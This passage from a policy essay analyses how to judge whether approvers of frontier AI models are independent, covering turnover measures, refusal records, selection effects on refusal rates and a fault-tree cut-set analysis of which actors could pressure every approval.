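An average can therefore hide a decisive weakness. A president who can dismiss every commissioner does not also need to control the agency's budget or internal organisation. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop later proposed a statistical model that estimates from the data how much each legal provision reveals about independence, so provisions need not count equally. For AI approvers, a simpler precaution would be to publish the lowest score next to the average.

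Hanretty and Koop also tested whether formal rules predict independence in practice, in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). To compare many agencies, they borrowed a measure from research on central banks, based on how often and when the people in charge leave. If agency heads tend to leave soon after a new government arrives, politicians are probably replacing them. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure, though the law explained only part of the variation.

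Martino Maggetti had been more sceptical in 2007, when he compared 16 European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The two findings are compatible, because legal protection can make independence more likely on average without guaranteeing it in any one agency. A drafter should therefore want formal rules, but should not treat them as proof of independence.

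Turnover is also an imperfect measure, because a head who always does what ministers want may keep the job for years. These were public regulators with legal powers, and nobody has shown that the results apply to a non-profit evaluator with 50 staff or to a cloud host.

### Signs that an approver can refuse

The most direct sign that an approver is independent is a documented refusal that harmed the developer's interests. Refusing a minor product is weak evidence of what the same body would do if a delay cost billions of dollars.

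How approvers are treated after a refusal may be better evidence of their independence than the refusal. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023, and most of them lost their seats within days. For each refusal, an assessor could check a year later whether the same people still had their posts, budget and access. Keeping all three after a refusal is better evidence of independence than having excellent rules that have never been tested.

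A drafter can test an approver's financial independence before any dispute by calculating how long it could operate without its largest payer. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year, gets $4 million of it from its largest payer and has $6 million in reserve. If that payer left, the evaluator could continue unchanged for 18 months. With $1 million in reserve, it would have three months, probably too little time to replace the money. The calculation should include any free services that the evaluator would have to start buying. Its agreement on access to models should last at least as long as the reserves.

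An evaluator's freedom to publish depends partly on its contract, and an outsider can ask who makes the final decision on redactions. Outsiders can also check the published reports. If none of an evaluator's 20 reports contains anything the developer would have preferred to leave out, either the developer has been exceptionally careful or the evaluator has not been free to publish. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare the evaluator's reports on companies that pay it or give it access with its reports on companies that do neither. The comparison requires similar models and similar access, and few evaluators have enough of either yet.

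A government could also submit a model with a planted fault and see whether the approver notices. This tests competence well, but it says little about independence if the approver knows it is a drill, because nobody will be angry if it refuses. To test independence, the drill would need a developer that seemed to want approval badly, and a developer might not agree to pretend.

### Why a low refusal rate is hard to interpret

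How often an approver refuses is an unreliable measure of its independence, because developers choose what to submit. They will usually avoid submitting a model to a strict approver if they expect a refusal, so an approver with a better reputation may have fewer occasions to refuse.

Suppose a developer plans 100 models, ten of them dangerous. A strict approver would catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models it reviewed. The developer knows this, so it looks for faults itself and drops nine of the ten before review. A lenient approver would catch only 10 per cent, so the developer doesn't look. Assume for simplicity that neither approver refuses safe models.

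| | Strict approver | Lenient approver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models dropped before submission | 9 | 0 |
| Models submitted | 91 | 100 |
| Expected refusals | 0.9 | 1 |
| Refusal rate | About 1% | 1% |
| Dangerous models released, on average | 0.1 | 9 |

The two approvers have almost the same refusal rate, but the lenient one lets through 90 times as many dangerous models. Nearly all the benefit of the strict approver comes from deterring developers from submitting dangerous models in the first place. The case for tolerating dependent approvers relies on this deterrent effect, which an approver that everyone knows to be weak does not have.

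A high refusal rate is also hard to interpret. It might reflect rigour, a new developer's poor work, hostility from a competing host or a president's quarrel with one company. A body could also refuse many minor models to look strict and then approve an important one.

There are also too few frontier models to estimate an approver's refusal rate precisely. An approver that has refused none of the ten models it reviewed could still have an underlying refusal rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). An approver that would refuse one model in five has about an 11 per cent chance of approving ten in a row.

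Better records would help more than better statistics. Each approver could keep a log for each model, starting with the developer's first inquiry and including applications the developer later changed or withdrew. If a developer added safeguards after the approver's questions, the log would show an influence that the refusal rate misses. The approver should write down its objections before the developer responds, because otherwise it could claim credit for changes the developer had already planned. Developers may resist such a log because it would also record their mistakes, but an approver could keep the details confidential and publish the totals.

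### Who could secure every approval

Even four approvers that each look fairly independent may not be independent as a set. Engineers can find weaknesses of this kind with fault-tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A combination that is enough to cause the event is called a cut set, and it is minimal if removing any one failure from it would prevent the event.

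For approvals, the unwanted event is that every approver accepts a model it would have refused without pressure. Each "failure" is a person or organisation using its power over an approver. The smallest minimal cut set is then the smallest group of people or organisations whose pressure would secure every approval.

The first step is to list each approver's dependencies. The table does this for the four-approver example, using the kinds of dependence described earlier. All the entries are invented.

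| Approver | Who can dismiss its leaders | Where its money comes from | Where its information comes from | Whose computers it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Investor | Fees that the investor sets | Developer's managers | Host |
| Evaluator | Its own trustees | Investor | Developer | Host |
| Cloud host | Investor, which owns it | Many customers | Its own records and the evaluator | Its own |
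| Regulator | President | Congress | Evaluator | Host |

The second step is to decide which ties are strong enough to count. Suppose an actor counts only if it can, on its own and within a year, dismiss an approver's leaders or cut off most of the approver's funding. The investor then controls the board, the evaluator and the host. The president controls the regulator. Congress doesn't count, because both houses would have to vote for a cut and the president could veto it.

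The third step is to combine the results. If I stands for pressure from the investor and P for pressure from the president, securing all four approvals takes

I and I and I and P

which is the same as I and P. The investor and whoever controls the regulator can therefore secure all four approvals between them. Adding the developer's chief executive would give a larger cut set, but not a minimal one, because the other two do not need the chief executive's help.

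The method is most useful for comparing possible changes to a rule:

| Change to the example | Smallest group that can secure approval | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Investor, president | 2 |
| A second agency under the same president must also approve | Investor, president | 2 |
| Any three of the four approvals are enough | Investor | 1 |
| The investor sells the host to an unconnected buyer | Investor, buyer, president | 3 |
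| The investor also gives up funding the evaluator, which gets an endowment | Investor, buyer, evaluator's trustees, president | 4 |

Adding the second agency raises the number of approvals to five but doesn't make collusion any harder. Selling the host leaves the number at four, but collusion would then require a third party to cooperate. A drafter who counted signatures rather than the people behind them would therefore prefer the first change.

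An analyst can ask the same question about blocking a model. When every approver must agree, the investor or the president could stop any release alone, both before and after the host's sale. A drafter worried about abuse of the veto should therefore publish the results for both approval and blocking, because a change that makes approval harder to arrange may not make it harder to block.

### What such a count can miss

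The result is only as accurate as the list of ties. Suppose the investor urgently needs the government's permission for a merger, and the president can grant or refuse it. The president might then be able to direct the investor, and through it the board, the evaluator and the host. The smallest group would fall from two to one, even though the dependency table had not changed.

Some of the new laws would help fill in the table. From 2027 a large private developer must tell the Illinois authorities who owns 5 per cent or more of it, though an investor with 4 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion would have $40 billion at stake and fall below that threshold. CalMatters' text of SB 813 requires verification organisations to report relevant funding changes every year, and the FRONTIER Act would make licence applicants name their proposed subcontractors. None of these texts requires anyone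 to collect all the approvers' ties in one place. Even a complete register of payments and shares would omit friendships and hopes of a future job.

The choice of which ties count can change the answer as much as a hidden tie can. The example did not count ties of information. If the board, the host and the regulator accept whatever the evaluator reports, the investor needs to put pressure only on the evaluator, and the developer could secure all four approvals alone by giving the evaluator false records. Counting ties of information therefore reduces the smallest group from two to one. A stricter test of what counts as a tie can make the group larger. If the investor supplied 40 per cent of the evaluator's budget and only majority funding counted as control, the smallest group would rise to three.

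An analyst should therefore publish results under several definitions. If the smallest group has four members under a strict definition and one under a loose one, the drafter knows which ties to investigate. A single score would hide this difference, much as Gilardi's average hides the loss of protection against dismissal.

The size of the group also does not indicate how likely its members are to cooperate. If members decided independently, two who would each agree to apply pressure 30 per cent of the time would both agree in 9 per cent of cases. Three who would each agree 80 per cent of the time would all agree in about 51 per cent, making the larger group the greater danger. Such estimates are mostly guesswork, and shared motives make them even less reliable, because a release worth billions to every member would tempt them all at once.

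Ties may also change between one model and the next, for example if an investor buys another share of a developer or an evaluator loses a donor. Each application would therefore have to include the analysis, with a named person responsible for updating it and a penalty for leaving out a tie. If the regulator did the analysis, somebody else would have to check the regulator's own ties.
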